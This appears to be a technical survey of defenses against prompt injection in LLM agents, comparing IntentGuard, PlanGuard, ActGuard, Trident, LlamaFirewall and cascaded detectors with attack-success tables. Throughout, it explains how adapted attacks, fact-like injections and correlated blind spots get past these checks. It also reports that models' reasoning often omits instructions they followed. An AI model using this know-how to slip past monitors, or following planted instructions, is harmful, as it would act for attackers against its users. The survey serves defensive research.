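Kang and colleagues tested IntentGuard on AgentDojo and on 440 tasks from Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on real websites. The agents ran on two open-weight models, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20B. They compared IntentGuard with PromptArmor, using the agent's own model as PromptArmor's detector. They used fixed attack templates as well as beam search, GCG and PAIR attacks, which they adapted to each defense. PAIR was the strongest of the adapted attacks. The table shows attack success rates.

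| Benchmark and model | Attack | No defense | PromptArmor | IntentGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, Qwen3-32B | Fixed templates | 46.8% | 25.9% | 4.3% |
| | PAIR | 72.3% | 65.9% | 9.2% |
| AgentDojo, gpt-oss-20B | Fixed templates | 49.1% | 27.8% | 5.1% |
| | PAIR | 73.1% | 67.1% | 10.4% |
| Mind2Web, Qwen3-32B | Fixed templates | 46.2% | 25.1% | 5.2% |
| | PAIR | 100% | 67.2% | 8.5% |
| Mind2Web, gpt-oss-20B | Fixed templates | 48.3% | 26.6% | 6.1% |
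| | PAIR | 72.6% | 66.1% | 10.9% |

IntentGuard's rates were between 3.9% and 6.4% under beam search and GCG. It kept most of its benefit under PAIR, while PromptArmor lost most of its benefit.

IntentGuard raised no false alarms on harmless tasks with either model. Utility without an attack stayed the same on AgentDojo. On Mind2Web, it fell from 84.0% to 81.0% with Qwen3-32B and rose from 74.0% to 74.5% with gpt-oss-20B. However, AgentDojo has only 97 harmless tasks, so the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3% per task.

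Using both lists works better than using either alone. On AgentDojo, PAIR attacks on Qwen3-32B succeeded about 30% of the time with only the opening list, just under 20% with only the revised one, and less than 10% with both. Many of the attacks that got past the opening list apparently worked by changing the model's plan later in its reasoning.

### Does the model list everything it follows?

Tracing can't help if the model follows an instruction without listing it. To see how often this happens, Kang and colleagues compared Qwen3-32B's lists with the agent's actions on AgentDojo under PAIR. They counted an instruction as followed if the simulated environment changed as the instruction required.

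| | Not listed | Listed |
|---|---|---|
| Not followed | 64.5% | 5.3% |
| Followed | 10.9% | 19.3% |

The list matches the model's behavior for 83.8% of instructions (the top-left and bottom-right cells combined). Kang and colleagues inspected the cases where the model listed an instruction but did not follow it, and found that it had tried to but made a mistake using the tool. They therefore consider the list truly unfaithful for only 10.9% of instructions.

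That figure overstates how complete the list is, because most of the agreement comes from instructions that the model neither listed nor followed. The model followed 30.2% of all instructions. It followed 10.9% of all instructions without listing them, which is about 36% of those it followed.

The table pools the user's instructions with the injected ones, so the share of obeyed injections that IntentGuard misses may differ from 36%. If the pool contains equal numbers of each, injected instructions that the model followed without listing would make up at most 4.6% of it, because each would be a successful attack and only 9.2% of attacks succeeded under PAIR. The rest of the 10.9% followed but not listed would be the user's own instructions, which are harmless to omit. But the miss rate for injections also depends on how many the model both listed and followed, which the table doesn't report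 separately. AgentDojo records which instructions are injected, so a separate table for them would show that miss rate.

Even so, the omissions are a problem for any defense that relies on the model to state its intent. Gong and Deng object that an attack that can manipulate the agent can probably manipulate its reasoning too. Kang and colleagues reply, in effect, that an order to hide an instruction is itself an instruction, so the model should list it as well. The PAIR results give this reply some support, since PAIR searched specifically for instructions the model would follow without listing.

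Research on other tasks also shows that models' reasoning often leaves out what influenced their answers. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models multiple-choice questions with hints. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged it in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to indirect injection in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They placed the same information about a user's preferences, such as political views, either in the user's message or in a tool output. Among answers that matched the preference, they checked how often the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 models, including gpt-oss-20B, stated this less often when the information came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points.

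Telling the models to attribute information to its source did not reliably help. It narrowed the gap in unstated influence between tool outputs and user messages on seven models and widened it on four. With gpt-oss-20B, the gap narrowed mainly because unstated influence from user messages increased. IntentGuard's omission rate could be lower, because it traces instructions rather than preferences and its prewritten reasoning is a stronger intervention than a request in the system prompt. But the models most often omitted the influence of tool outputs, which is the input IntentGuard most needs them to report.

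Gema and colleagues also found that models stated their decision less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material, such as an email thread, than when a summary spelled it out. Similarly, a model could fail to list an injection written as a fact. If an email gives a false new account number for a supplier, the model may pay that account because the user asked it to pay the supplier. The model's list would contain only the user's request, and IntentGuard would have nothing suspicious to trace.

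### When the user wants the agent to follow a document

IntentGuard treats every instruction from untrusted text as malicious, even the items on a to-do list that the user wants done. Kang and colleagues' solution is to have the user label the document as trusted. This fits alert mode, where the user can approve the instruction, but recovery mode would mask the items and leave the agent with nothing to do.

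*Trident* (2026), another defense for agents, grades requests by how much of the task they leave to the content the agent reads. A request to tell Jane that the user will be 15 minutes late specifies everything. A request to finish the tasks in Jane's email about a weekend buffet specifies the sender and the subject but not the tasks. "Do what Jane's email says" specifies only where to look, and *Trident* argues that no policy can always separate the user's intent from an attacker's for such a request.

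Attacks also succeed more often when users leave more decisions to the agent. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how precisely the user specified them. When the action depended on the contents of a document, the benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded in 87.5% of cases against an undefended agent running on GPT-4o-mini. In the other two groups, where the user's request specified the action, the rates were 63.9% and 43.3%.

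IntentGuard's false-positive rate of zero is puzzling because AgentDojo contains tasks of this kind. If a user asks the agent to do everything on an online to-do list, the model should list the items as instructions it intends to follow, and IntentGuard should trace them to the web page and intervene. Perhaps Kang and colleagues did not count this as a false alarm, or perhaps the model left the items off its list. If it left them off, the false-positive rate looks better than it should.

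Deciding whether to approve an alert can require careful judgment. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) describes pairs of nearly identical emails. In one pair, the user has asked the agent to handle scheduling emails for a workshop and send confirmations if ready. The harmless email invites the agent to send a confirmation, while the malicious one claims that the agent already has approval to act. A check must establish whether the user gave that approval to tell the emails apart. IntentGuard would trace each instruction to its email and raise an alert both times, so the user would have to notice the false claim.

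Frequent alerts could also make users careless. On a benchmark of tasks that depend on untrusted content, *Trident*'s system asked for approval about once per attacked run. Only 5.7% to 8.8% of those requests showed the attacker's action, so a user would see roughly 10 to 17 legitimate requests for each one they should refuse.

### Checking each action against a plan

PlanGuard, from April 2026, doesn't need the agent to describe its intentions. Like Meta's AlignmentCheck, it compares the agent's actions with the user's request. A separate model, the isolated planner, receives only the request $I$ and the descriptions of the available tools $T$. It produces a reference set of expected actions:

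$$S_{\text{ref}} = \mathcal{P}(I, T).$$

Each action consists of a tool and its arguments, which are the details the tool needs, such as a date or an address. The planner never reads emails or web pages, so text planted there can't influence the reference set. Before the agent's action runs, PlanGuard applies these rules:

- If the tool and arguments exactly match an expected action, the action runs.
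- If the tool isn't in the reference set, PlanGuard blocks the action.
- If the tool is in the set but the arguments differ, a judge decides whether the difference is harmless.

In the calendar example, the planner's set of expected actions would include reading the calendar and creating the lunch event. PlanGuard would block the email to Mark Black because the set contains no action that sends email. If the agent wrote the time as "12 pm" and the planner had written "12:00", the judge should still allow the event.

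Gong and Deng tested PlanGuard on InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 injection cases in which attackers try either to cause direct harm, such as transferring money, or to steal data. They used the model DeepSeek-V3.2 throughout. They told the agent to obey any command it found in a tool output, so that its own safety training would not hide the effect of the defense.

| Defense | ASR, direct harm | ASR, data theft | FPR, direct harm | FPR, data theft |
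|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.90% | 88.67% | – | – |
| Rules only | 0% | 0% | 27.00% | 38.01% |
| Rules and judge | 0% | 0% | 0.97% | 3.28% |

PlanGuard reduced the attack success rate from 72.8% to 0%, with a false-positive rate of 1.49%. The judge makes the system more usable, since exact rules alone flagged more than a quarter of harmless cases.

The perfect security score is weak evidence that the defense would stop other kinds of attack. InjecAgent pairs each user task with an unrelated attacker goal, so a rule that blocks unexpected tools works well on it. The rules stopped every attack without the judge. The experiment shows that the judge reduces false alarms, but it barely tests whether the judge would catch an attack that uses an expected tool with the wrong arguments.

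The judge is also more exposed to attack than the planner because it reads the agent's reasoning about the action, which a planted instruction may have influenced. Gong and Deng argue that attackers would struggle to fool the judge through a tool call's arguments because tools reject badly formatted values. Format checks would protect a date field, but an email body can contain almost any text. Gong and Deng did not test attacks on the judge.

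### Expected tool, wrong argument

Gong and Deng acknowledge that PlanGuard can't fully check a request such as "Pay the bill in the email". The account and the amount are in an email that the planner isn't allowed to read. The same limitation let attacks through on AgentDojo's bill-payment tasks.

*ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks both the choice of tool and the arguments before each action. On one part of AgentDyn, a benchmark of longer tasks, attacks succeeded in 3.0% of cases against the full system and in 24.5% without the argument checks.

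*Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tests a check designed for this gap. In 110 attacked tasks, the agent proposed 17 calls with a corrupted argument, and the check blocked all of them. It allowed 48 of 50 harmless tasks, all of them email requests. The median decision took 63.6 milliseconds, not counting the model call that would extract the user's intent. The researchers supplied the correct intent themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how well the check works when a model has to infer it. With only 17 calls to block, the true blocking rate could be as low as about 82%.

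### When nobody can plan the task in advance

A plan based only on the user's request may leave out steps that become necessary later. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy something, and the shop's website requires a login code sent by email. If the plan didn't include reading email, PlanGuard would block that step and the purchase would fail.

InjecAgent can't measure this drawback because its tasks have only one step. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) count only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as requiring the agent to change its plan based on what it reads. *Trident* counts 20 tasks that depend on such data. Li and colleagues wrote 60 tasks that all require replanning and that include helpful instructions from third parties. The table shows results for agents running on GPT-4o.

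| Defense | How it uses the request | Utility without attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| DRIFT | Makes a plan, but can allow changes | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| Tool Filter | Keeps only the tools that seem necessary at the start | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| CaMeL | Turns the request into a fixed program | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The test did not include PlanGuard or IntentGuard. PlanGuard would probably lose a lot of utility too, since it blocks any tool outside its advance plan. IntentGuard does not plan in advance, but it could mask the helpful instructions that these tasks depend on.

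ActGuard tries to avoid the problem by predicting only the next step. While choosing an action, the agent also names one to three tools that it might use next. Wang, Gu and colleagues compared such predictions with plans for the whole task. Without an attack, the complete plans matched what happened in 10% to 16% of cases, compared with 59% to 72% for the next-step predictions. Under attack, the complete plans never matched. This comparison is somewhat unfair to PlanGuard, because it needs the right set of actions but not the right order.

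An unexpected tool doesn't automatically lead ActGuard to block the action. Instead, the software looks for text that could have caused the change. Let $f$ be the tool the agent chose, $f_0$ the most likely of the expected tools, and $H$ everything the agent has read and done so far. The software masks a passage $s$ from the tool outputs and calculates

$$\Delta(s) = \bigl[\ell(f \mid H) - \ell(f \mid H \setminus s)\bigr] - \bigl[\ell(f_0 \mid H) - \ell(f_0 \mid H \setminus s)\bigr],$$

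where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token that a model assigns to the tool's name, and $H \setminus s$ is the history without the passage. In the calendar example, masking the planted line should make sending an email less likely and creating an event more likely. Both changes increase $\Delta(s)$. If the score is above zero, a judge examines the passage and decides whether it is an injection. ActGuard then masks only the confirmed passages and has the agent choose again.

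Even when the agent predicted the tool, ActGuard searches earlier tool outputs for the text in the arguments and sends the closest passages to the judge. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent's model, ActGuard cut the attack success rate on AgentDyn from 51.1% to 2.1% and raised utility under attack from 35.4% to 47.5%. Tasks took 106 seconds instead of 54. By default, a smaller model calculates $\Delta(s)$, so the score shows which text would influence that model, and not necessarily the agent's own.

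*Trident* instead limits what the planner can learn from untrusted text. One model reads the text but has no tools. It can answer the planner's questions only with values from a fixed set, such as yes or no. Any free text stays sealed, so the planner may place it in an email but cannot read it. Another model writes the task's policy using only trusted information, and ordinary software checks every proposed tool call against that policy. If an email asks for a payment, the planner can respond to the request, but the policy can require an account number from the company's own supplier records, so a false number in the email would not help the attacker.

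On 45 new tasks that require reading untrusted content, *Trident*'s system completed 54.2% under attack with GPT-4.1, compared with 20.2% for an undefended agent and 9.8% for CaMeL. It cost about eight times as much per run as the undefended agent. No attack succeeded when a simulated user refused every approval request that showed the attacker's action. When the user approved every request, 175 attacks succeeded, or 3.4% to 4.8% of runs depending on the model. Of these, 148 were on tasks in which the content decided what the agent should do, so the attacker's action looked like another action the task required.

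## Combining the stages

The previous sections described checks on the request in a message, on its relation to the permitted task, and on the action an agent is about to take. An operator who runs several of these checks must decide their order, which inputs go on to a slower check, how to combine the verdicts, and how to respond to a flag.

### Requiring two flags or one

Suppose stage one catches 95% of attacks and flags 10% of harmless inputs, while stage two catches 90% and flags 5%. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so stage two is no more likely to miss an attack that stage one missed than one it caught.

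If the pipeline flags an input only when both stages do, the rates multiply:

$$\text{TPR} = 0.95 \times 0.90 = 85.5\%, \qquad \text{FPR} = 0.10 \times 0.05 = 0.5\%.$$

If one flag is enough, an attack gets through only when both stages miss it, and a harmless input only when both clear it:

$$\text{TPR} = 1 - 0.05 \times 0.10 = 99.5\%, \qquad \text{FPR} = 1 - 0.90 \times 0.95 = 14.5\%.$$

The table shows the average result for 10,000 messages, of which 100 are attacks.

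| Rule | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage one alone | 95 | 5 | 990 |
| Stage two alone | 90 | 10 | 495 |
| Both must flag | 85.5 | 14.5 | 49.5 |
| Either suffices | 99.5 | 0.5 | 1,435.5 |

Neither rule is better in general. Few operators could block 1,400 harmless messages to stop 100 attacks, but many would accept that rate of false alarms on bank transfers, where mistakes are expensive and checking again takes little effort. The same pipeline can use different rules for different actions.

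### Shared blind spots

Independence is a strong assumption. Let $J$ be the share of attacks that both stages miss. $J$ is 0.5% if the stages' errors are independent, but 5% if stage two misses everything that stage one misses. In the second case, the "either" rule catches only 95% of attacks, and stage two adds false alarms without catching any more attacks.

The "both" rule catches $1 - 0.05 - 0.10 + J$ of attacks, so shared misses raise its detection rate from 85.5% to as much as 90%. Shared false alarms hurt this rule. If stage one also flags every harmless input that stage two flags, the false-positive rate rises from 0.5% to 5%.

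Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the overlap on 1,119 proposed agent actions, 560 of which a check should have blocked. The checks were a set of 174 text-matching rules and four judges.

| Pair | Missed separately | Missed by both if independent | Actually missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |

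Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

$$n_{\text{mult}} = \frac{\ln P_{\text{joint}}}{\ln g}.$$

Here $P_{\text{joint}}$ is the share of attacks that every layer misses, and $g$ is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. The two judges together are equivalent to $\ln 0.052 / \ln 0.105$, or about 1.3 independent layers. The rules and the judge together are equivalent to about 2.1, so they work as well as two independent layers.

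The judges' misses may overlap because the judges work alike, or because some attacks are hard for anyone to spot. Yang could not separate these explanations. The result for rules is also less reliable than it looks, because their developers had tuned them on some of the test actions. On a set from areas the rules didn't target, they missed 52.9% of the actions they should have blocked. An attacker who knows the rules could do more damage, but Yang did not test against such an attacker.

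A stage's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to what it added to the other stages. Extra rules for cloud systems cut the rule set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but caught no attacks that a group of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of attacks by itself, yet caught a few that the judges had missed.

Injection detectors can also miss the same attacks. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found that released detectors respond more to harmful-looking content than to the structure of an injection, and that a judge shared their blind spot for hijacks. The planted line about forwarding invoices contains nothing that looks harmful, so a classifier and a judge might both pass it. An operator can check for this by counting the attacks that both miss, but the check requires enough misses to be informative. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a guard model blocked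 96% of attacks, which left too little variation to measure a correlation.

### Sending only some inputs onward

A pipeline can run as a cascade, in which a check that uses little compute selects the inputs for a check that uses more. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 image-recognition system whose fast first layer discarded most of the negative examples.

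In the example above, if only flagged messages go to stage two, it examines 95 attacks and 990 harmless messages, about 11% of the traffic. The final verdicts are the same as under the "both" rule, with much less computation. But stage two cannot catch the five attacks that stage one missed, because they never reach it. *When Efficiency Backfires* (2026) makes this point about cascades of language models in general.

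The opposite arrangement blocks whatever stage one flags and sends the rest to stage two, which gives the "either" rule. It saves little, because stage two would still have to examine 8,915 of the 10,000 messages.

A cascade can't catch an attack that its first stage misses, so it makes sense to set the first threshold low and accept false alarms there. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a jailbreak filter that works this way. Its first stage flags the vast majority of known attacks. Its second stage, set to flag 0.1% of ordinary chats when run alone, rechecks the flagged exchanges, and its result is final. The first stage uses about a third as much compute per exchange as the second, but accounts for about 77% of the total because it runs on every exchange. These figures imply that roughly a tenth of exchanges go to the second stage, and that the cascade uses a bit under half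 the compute needed to run the second stage on all of them.

Anthropic uses a similar arrangement to approve an agent's actions. A model first answers yes or no in a single token, then reasons at length only if that answer would block the action. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own explanations. BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code’s Auto Mode Actually Solve?* explains that this keeps the agent from persuading the model to approve an action. It also reports a false-positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real requests, and miss rates of 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic data leaks and 17% on 52 actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

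The second stage can remove false alarms without losing any attacks if it confirms every attack the first stage finds. In *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026), a study of injections in legal contracts, Claude Haiku screened each contract and passed those it flagged to a larger model. The false-positive rate fell to zero, detection stayed at 90%, and the cascade cost 6.5 times less than running the larger model on every contract. Using Haiku alone with a 95% confidence threshold did worse, catching 84.4% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 0.53%. It also flagged 65% of a control set of harmless text addressed to machines, while the cascade flagged none.

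Other cascades pass on only the inputs the first stage is unsure about. This relies on the first stage being unsure when it is wrong. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea in a 2026 revision of a pipeline from December 2025. The revised pipeline checks inputs against text patterns, then runs a lightweight word-based classifier, then a small neural network. Each stage can block an input, allow it or pass it on.

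When attacks came from familiar sources, the lightweight classifier handled 80% of prompts on its own, almost as accurately as the best models. When attacks came from new sources, it confidently labeled 72% of them harmless, so they never reached the neural network. The classifier gave almost no weight to words absent from its training data, and it counted the lack of risk signals as evidence of safety. Sending 20% of the inputs from new sources to the neural network raised the pipeline's F1 score only from 0.435 to 0.573.

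A router can fail even more completely by never calling the next stage. In Quincozes, Souza and colleagues' *Who Guards the Guard?*, a hybrid system applied fixed rules and called a language model only if certain suspicious patterns appeared. It stopped all 228 attack attempts during development. The researchers then froze the system and wrote 42 new attacks and 20 harmless texts that resembled attacks. The attack success rate was 54.76%, the same as with the rules alone, because the router never called the language model in 744 runs. Recording which stages examine each input would reveal this failure quickly.

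### What to do with a flag

Blocking is the simplest response. Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* describes an AI travel agent that encounters a poisoned blog. If a classifier flags the page, the software drops it before the agent reads it. If the classifier misses it and the agent starts collecting the user's chat history to send to the attacker, a later check halts the agent. The agent can still use other sources after a page is dropped, but halting it abandons the user's task.

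Removing only the suspicious passage, as IntentGuard does when it masks a planted line, preserves more of the task. But removal can delete text the user needs. *SecFid* tested 48 configurations on tasks such as translation, where the agent should translate an embedded instruction rather than obey it. The most secure defenses dropped roughly a quarter to a half of the content they should have kept. A milder option is to leave the passage in place and add a warning. Anthropic does this for suspicious tool output, telling the agent to follow the user's actual request. The agent keeps the information, but the protection depends on the agent heeding the warning.

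Asking the user is less safe than it seems, because people approve too much. Hyrax reports an Anthropic test in which human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more approval requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* adds that the automated check's block rate did not change with session length. Anthropic is reporting on its own product, but the testers' decline fits the earlier concern about frequent alerts. An operator should probably reserve approval requests for a few consequential actions.

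Published results also depend on whether a request for review counts as a successful defense. Of the 560 actions that one of Yang's judges should have blocked, it escalated 47 to human review. Five of the study's conclusions reversed depending on whether those were counted as caught or missed.

Logging a flag without acting on it stops no attacks and doesn't make the agent less useful. It therefore suits a new detector whose false alarms the operator hasn't yet measured, or a weak signal that matters only if others follow.

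The operator must also decide what happens when a check produces no usable verdict. When Quincozes and colleagues used a language model to clean every tool input and output, 33 of 744 runs failed because the model was unavailable or returned badly formatted text. Their software then passed the original content through. Attacks succeeded in 255 of 504 attack runs (50.6%) when these failures were included, and in 47.1% of those with valid responses. Blocking content when the check fails would keep uncleaned text from getting through, but it would also stop the agent whenever the checker stops working.

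That cleaning method came from *Indirect Prompt Injections*, which reported the lowest attack success rate, or zero, on four public benchmarks. It also found serious flaws in those benchmarks, and the much weaker result on new attacks is a good reason to take that finding seriously. The guard models also differed, so the benchmarks may not explain the whole gap.

### What each stage adds

LlamaFirewall is an open-source system that Meta released in 2025 and uses in its own products. In *LlamaFirewall*, Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) combine Prompt Guard 2, a classifier that screens incoming text, with AlignmentCheck, a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. They describe AlignmentCheck as still experimental. According to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, they tested the system on AgentDojo with ten models. *Securing Application-to-Application Traffic with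 AI/AGI/ML-Powered Virtual Firewalls* (Gentyala, 2025) gives the results for each stage.

| Defense | ASR | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.63% | 47.73% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.53% | 47.01% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.89% | 43.09% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.68% |

The two stages tend somewhat to miss the same attacks. Of the attacks that originally succeeded, 42.7% still succeed against Prompt Guard 2 alone and 16.4% against AlignmentCheck alone. If the two stages' errors were independent, 7.0% would get past both, and the attack success rate would be 1.23% instead of the actual 1.75%.

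AlignmentCheck provides most of the security and causes most of the loss in utility. An operator who already runs AlignmentCheck can add the classifier to stop about 40% of the remaining successful attacks, which lowers utility by 0.4 percentage points. Adding AlignmentCheck to the classifier stops about 77% of the attacks that get past the classifier alone, but lowers utility by 4.3 points. The agents completed fewer than half of their tasks even without a defense, so the loss could be quite different for newer agents.

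A second check can also add very little. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) detected 93.1% of jailbreaks by checking the input and 93.9% after it also checked the output. The output check caught only about one in nine of the jailbreaks that the input check missed.

Majhi and colleagues compared several combinations of stages on 1,456 attacks in the original December 2025 version of their pipeline. One stage compares a prompt with a database of known attacks, and another, a support vector machine (SVM), is a simple classifier based on word frequencies. ShieldGemma is a larger safety model. Attacks that no stage blocked went to the model gpt-oss-20b.

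| Stages | Blocked | Reached the model | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack database, trained classifiers | 737 | 719 | 15 |
| Text patterns, attack database, trained classifiers, ShieldGemma | 957 | 499 | 4 |
| SVM, attack database, trained classifiers | 1,405 | 51 | 0 |

The published attack success rates for these rows are 2.09%, 0.27% and 0%, but the first is a percentage of the attacks that reached the model and the second is a percentage of all 1,456 attacks. As percentages of all attacks, the three rates are 1.03%, 0.27% and 0%.

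The table reflects gpt-oss-20b's own resistance to attacks more than the effect of the stages. With the weakest combination, the model itself resisted all but 15 of the 719 attacks it received. At that rate, 51 attacks would produce about one success, so seeing none with the last combination isn't strong evidence that it is perfectly secure.

The SVM may account for all of the attacks that the combination blocked. By itself it caught 96.50% of attacks on the test set, the same share that the three stages blocked together. The paper wrongly cites this figure as evidence that the SVM rarely blocks harmless prompts, but it measures only the share of attacks caught. The SVM's overall accuracy was lower, at 93.40%, so it must have flagged more than 6.6% of harmless prompts.

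*AttackEval* (Wang, 2026; not the Wang who worked on PromptSleuth) adds defenses to an email assistant one layer at a time: a keyword filter, then a search for structural signs such as encoded text, then an intent-aware layer modeled on PromptSleuth. The test set has 250 attacks, 25 of each of ten types. On average across the types, 56% of attacks got past the keyword filter, 43% got past the first two layers, and 36% got past all three.

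The intent-aware layer that seems to provide this modest benefit is a set of rules, with no language model interpreting the requests. The assistant is also a rule-based simulation, and an attack counts as successful if it passes the filters, whether or not a real agent would obey it. *AttackEval* therefore measures how well one set of rules imitates intent analysis.

The share of disguised or encoded attacks that got through rose from 72% to 76% when Wang added the intent-aware layer. This result doesn't fit even this design, because a layer that can only add flags can't let more attacks through.

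The most alarming figure, a 97.6% success rate for encoding combined with emotional appeals, comes from a formula rather than an experiment. Wang assumed that a combined attack succeeds if either part would have succeeded alone, then added a bonus of 4 to 14 percentage points. But a combined attack could easily succeed less often than either part alone, because each part may leave signs that a filter can detect, giving the filter two chances to catch the attack.

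### Following an attack through its steps

An indirect injection has to pass several points before it does harm, and an operator can place a check at each. Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026) studied these points in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, using 461,640 submissions to LLMail-Inject, a public contest to attack an email assistant. An attack succeeded fully if the assistant retrieved the email, the email got past the defense, and the assistant then called the email tool with the right destination and content.

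The defense detected 49.7% of submissions after retrieval. Another 46.8% got past it but did not lead to a tool call, and only 0.72% succeeded fully. A detector trained to recognize "attacks" would treat all three groups alike.

Hashmi and colleagues trained classifiers to predict how far each submission would get. One test used a random split of all the submissions, so variations on the same attack could end up in both the training and test sets. A harder test used the contest's first phase for training and its second for testing. The table shows F1 scores.

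| Prediction | Random split | Phase 1 to phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The attack gets past the defense | 0.821 | 0.457 |
| The assistant calls the tool | 0.527 | 0.077 |
| The attack fully succeeds | 0.167 | 0.000 |

Random splits overstate these classifiers' performance. Badly placed thresholds explain part of the drop. Choosing the best threshold for phase 2 in hindsight would raise the scores to 0.654, 0.137 and 0.024, but two of the three predictions would still be nearly useless on later attacks.

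Hashmi and colleagues conclude that the last steps are easier to predict, but this depends on the metric. Once the assistant has called the tool, their classifier predicts whether the destination is correct with an F1 of 0.939 in phase 2. F1 can be high just because most cases are positive. If 88% of destinations were correct, always answering "correct" would score about 0.94. The classifier's AUROC, which does not depend on that proportion, was only 0.625, not far above guessing. AUROC was higher (0.704) for predicting whether an attack that got past the defense would lead to a tool call, which they call the hard step. Checking a tool's arguments before it runs is still sensible, mainly because the software can compare the actual address with the user's request instead of predicting anything from the email.

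Their full detector combines scores instead of counting flags. Let $s_k$ be the score from component $k$, such as the text classifier, a step's classifier or a comparison of the email with the user's request. A logistic model turns these into one probability:

$$P(\text{attack}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \sum_k w_k s_k)}}.$$

It learns the weights $w_k$ and the constant $b$ from examples. Several weak signals can then together trigger a flag, and a noisy component gets a small weight.

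With the threshold set to limit false alarms, the text classifier and rules alone averaged an F1 of 0.281 across five benchmarks. Adding the classifiers for each step raised this to 0.348. Comparing the email with the user's request, without the step classifiers, reached 0.386, and combining all the components reached 0.406. The difference between the last two scores is well within the variation between runs, so modeling each step seems to add little once the detector compares the email with the request.

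### One model call or several

Hashmi and colleagues also gave the task to a single judge, GPT-4.1-mini, without training it. NotInject is a collection of harmless texts that contain words typical of attacks. NVIDIA's collection has 1,272 injections aimed at agents with tools. Both detectors used strict thresholds.

| Measure | Staged detector | Single judge |
|---|---|---|
| False positives on NotInject | 2.06% | 1.77% |
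| Attacks caught in NVIDIA's collection | 2.33% | 75.16% |
| F1 on BIPIA | 0.732 | 0.625 |
| F1 on LLMail-Inject | 0.665 | 0.891 |

The judge did better on three of the four measures, and by a wide margin on NVIDIA's attacks. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the staged detector relies on word frequencies and rules and can run locally without calling a language model. Still, the result shows that using stages doesn't make up for components that can't understand the text.

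One well-posed model call is probably enough when all the relevant information is available at once, as when PromptSleuth compares a user's message with the system prompt. A second judge reading the same message would add delay and, on Yang's figures, count as only about a third of an independent layer. In the contract study, the larger model separated attacks from harmless contracts perfectly on its own, so the only reason to run Haiku first was to save money.

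A separate stage is worth its delay when it can use information that the first stage lacks. For example, a check on incoming email runs before the agent chooses a forwarding address, so it can't check that address. Stages also need to be separate when one component, such as the planner in PlanGuard, must not read hostile text. Separating them is useful when ordinary code can answer part of the question exactly, such as whether an account number is on an approved list.

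High traffic is the other good reason to combine the stages. The smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 takes about 19 milliseconds per input, according to Gentyala, while PromptSleuth took 1.8 seconds with GPT-4.1-mini. If PromptSleuth examined only the 11% of messages flagged in the opening example, the average delay would be about 0.2 seconds, though each flagged message would still take nearly two seconds. A slow check before every forward or delete command would delay the email agent even less, because sorting the morning's mail doesn't normally involve either.

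## Measuring errors on ordinary traffic and known attacks

The examples in the last section assumed an error rate for each stage. An operator choosing a real detector has to find those rates. Liu's October 2026 comparison of released detectors gives good reasons to distrust public benchmark scores as a source for them. It also describes a test that an operator can build from the agent's own tool outputs. That test should predict errors in deployment much better than the benchmarks do, at least against attackers who don't adapt.

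### Building a test from the agent's own tool calls

Many benchmarks consist of prompts and documents, but a detector inside an agent mostly reads records, lists and short confirmations. Liu's procedure starts from those:

1. Take tasks with a known correct sequence of tool calls. Run the calls without a language model and save every output. Nobody has planted anything, so all the outputs are harmless.
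2. Insert attack text wherever an outsider could write, and run the same calls again. An output that differs from its clean version contains an attack, and an unchanged output is harmless.
3. Set the detector's threshold so that it flags only a small share of harmless outputs, such as 1%. Then measure how many attacks it catches.
4. Count the blocked tasks, meaning tasks in which the detector flags at least one harmless output.
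5. Search the detector's training data for texts from the test.

For the email agent, the correct calls might list the morning's mail, open each message and apply a label. The attack text would go into subject lines and message bodies but not the list of labels, because only the company can edit that list.

Comparing the two runs is safer than searching the outputs for the attack text. Liu tried searching first, but AgentDojo adds line breaks to long passages when it formats tool outputs, so the search missed every output containing a particular multi-line attack and labeled them all harmless. A detector that caught those attacks would have appeared to raise false alarms.

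The share of attacks a detector catches depends heavily on its threshold. At its default setting, PIGuard caught 73.1% of the AgentDojo attacks but also flagged 20.0% of the harmless outputs. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless outputs, it caught 2.1% of the attacks. Liu chose each threshold on the same harmless outputs used to measure the result, which favors the detectors. An operator can avoid this bias by choosing the threshold on one set of outputs and checking it on another.

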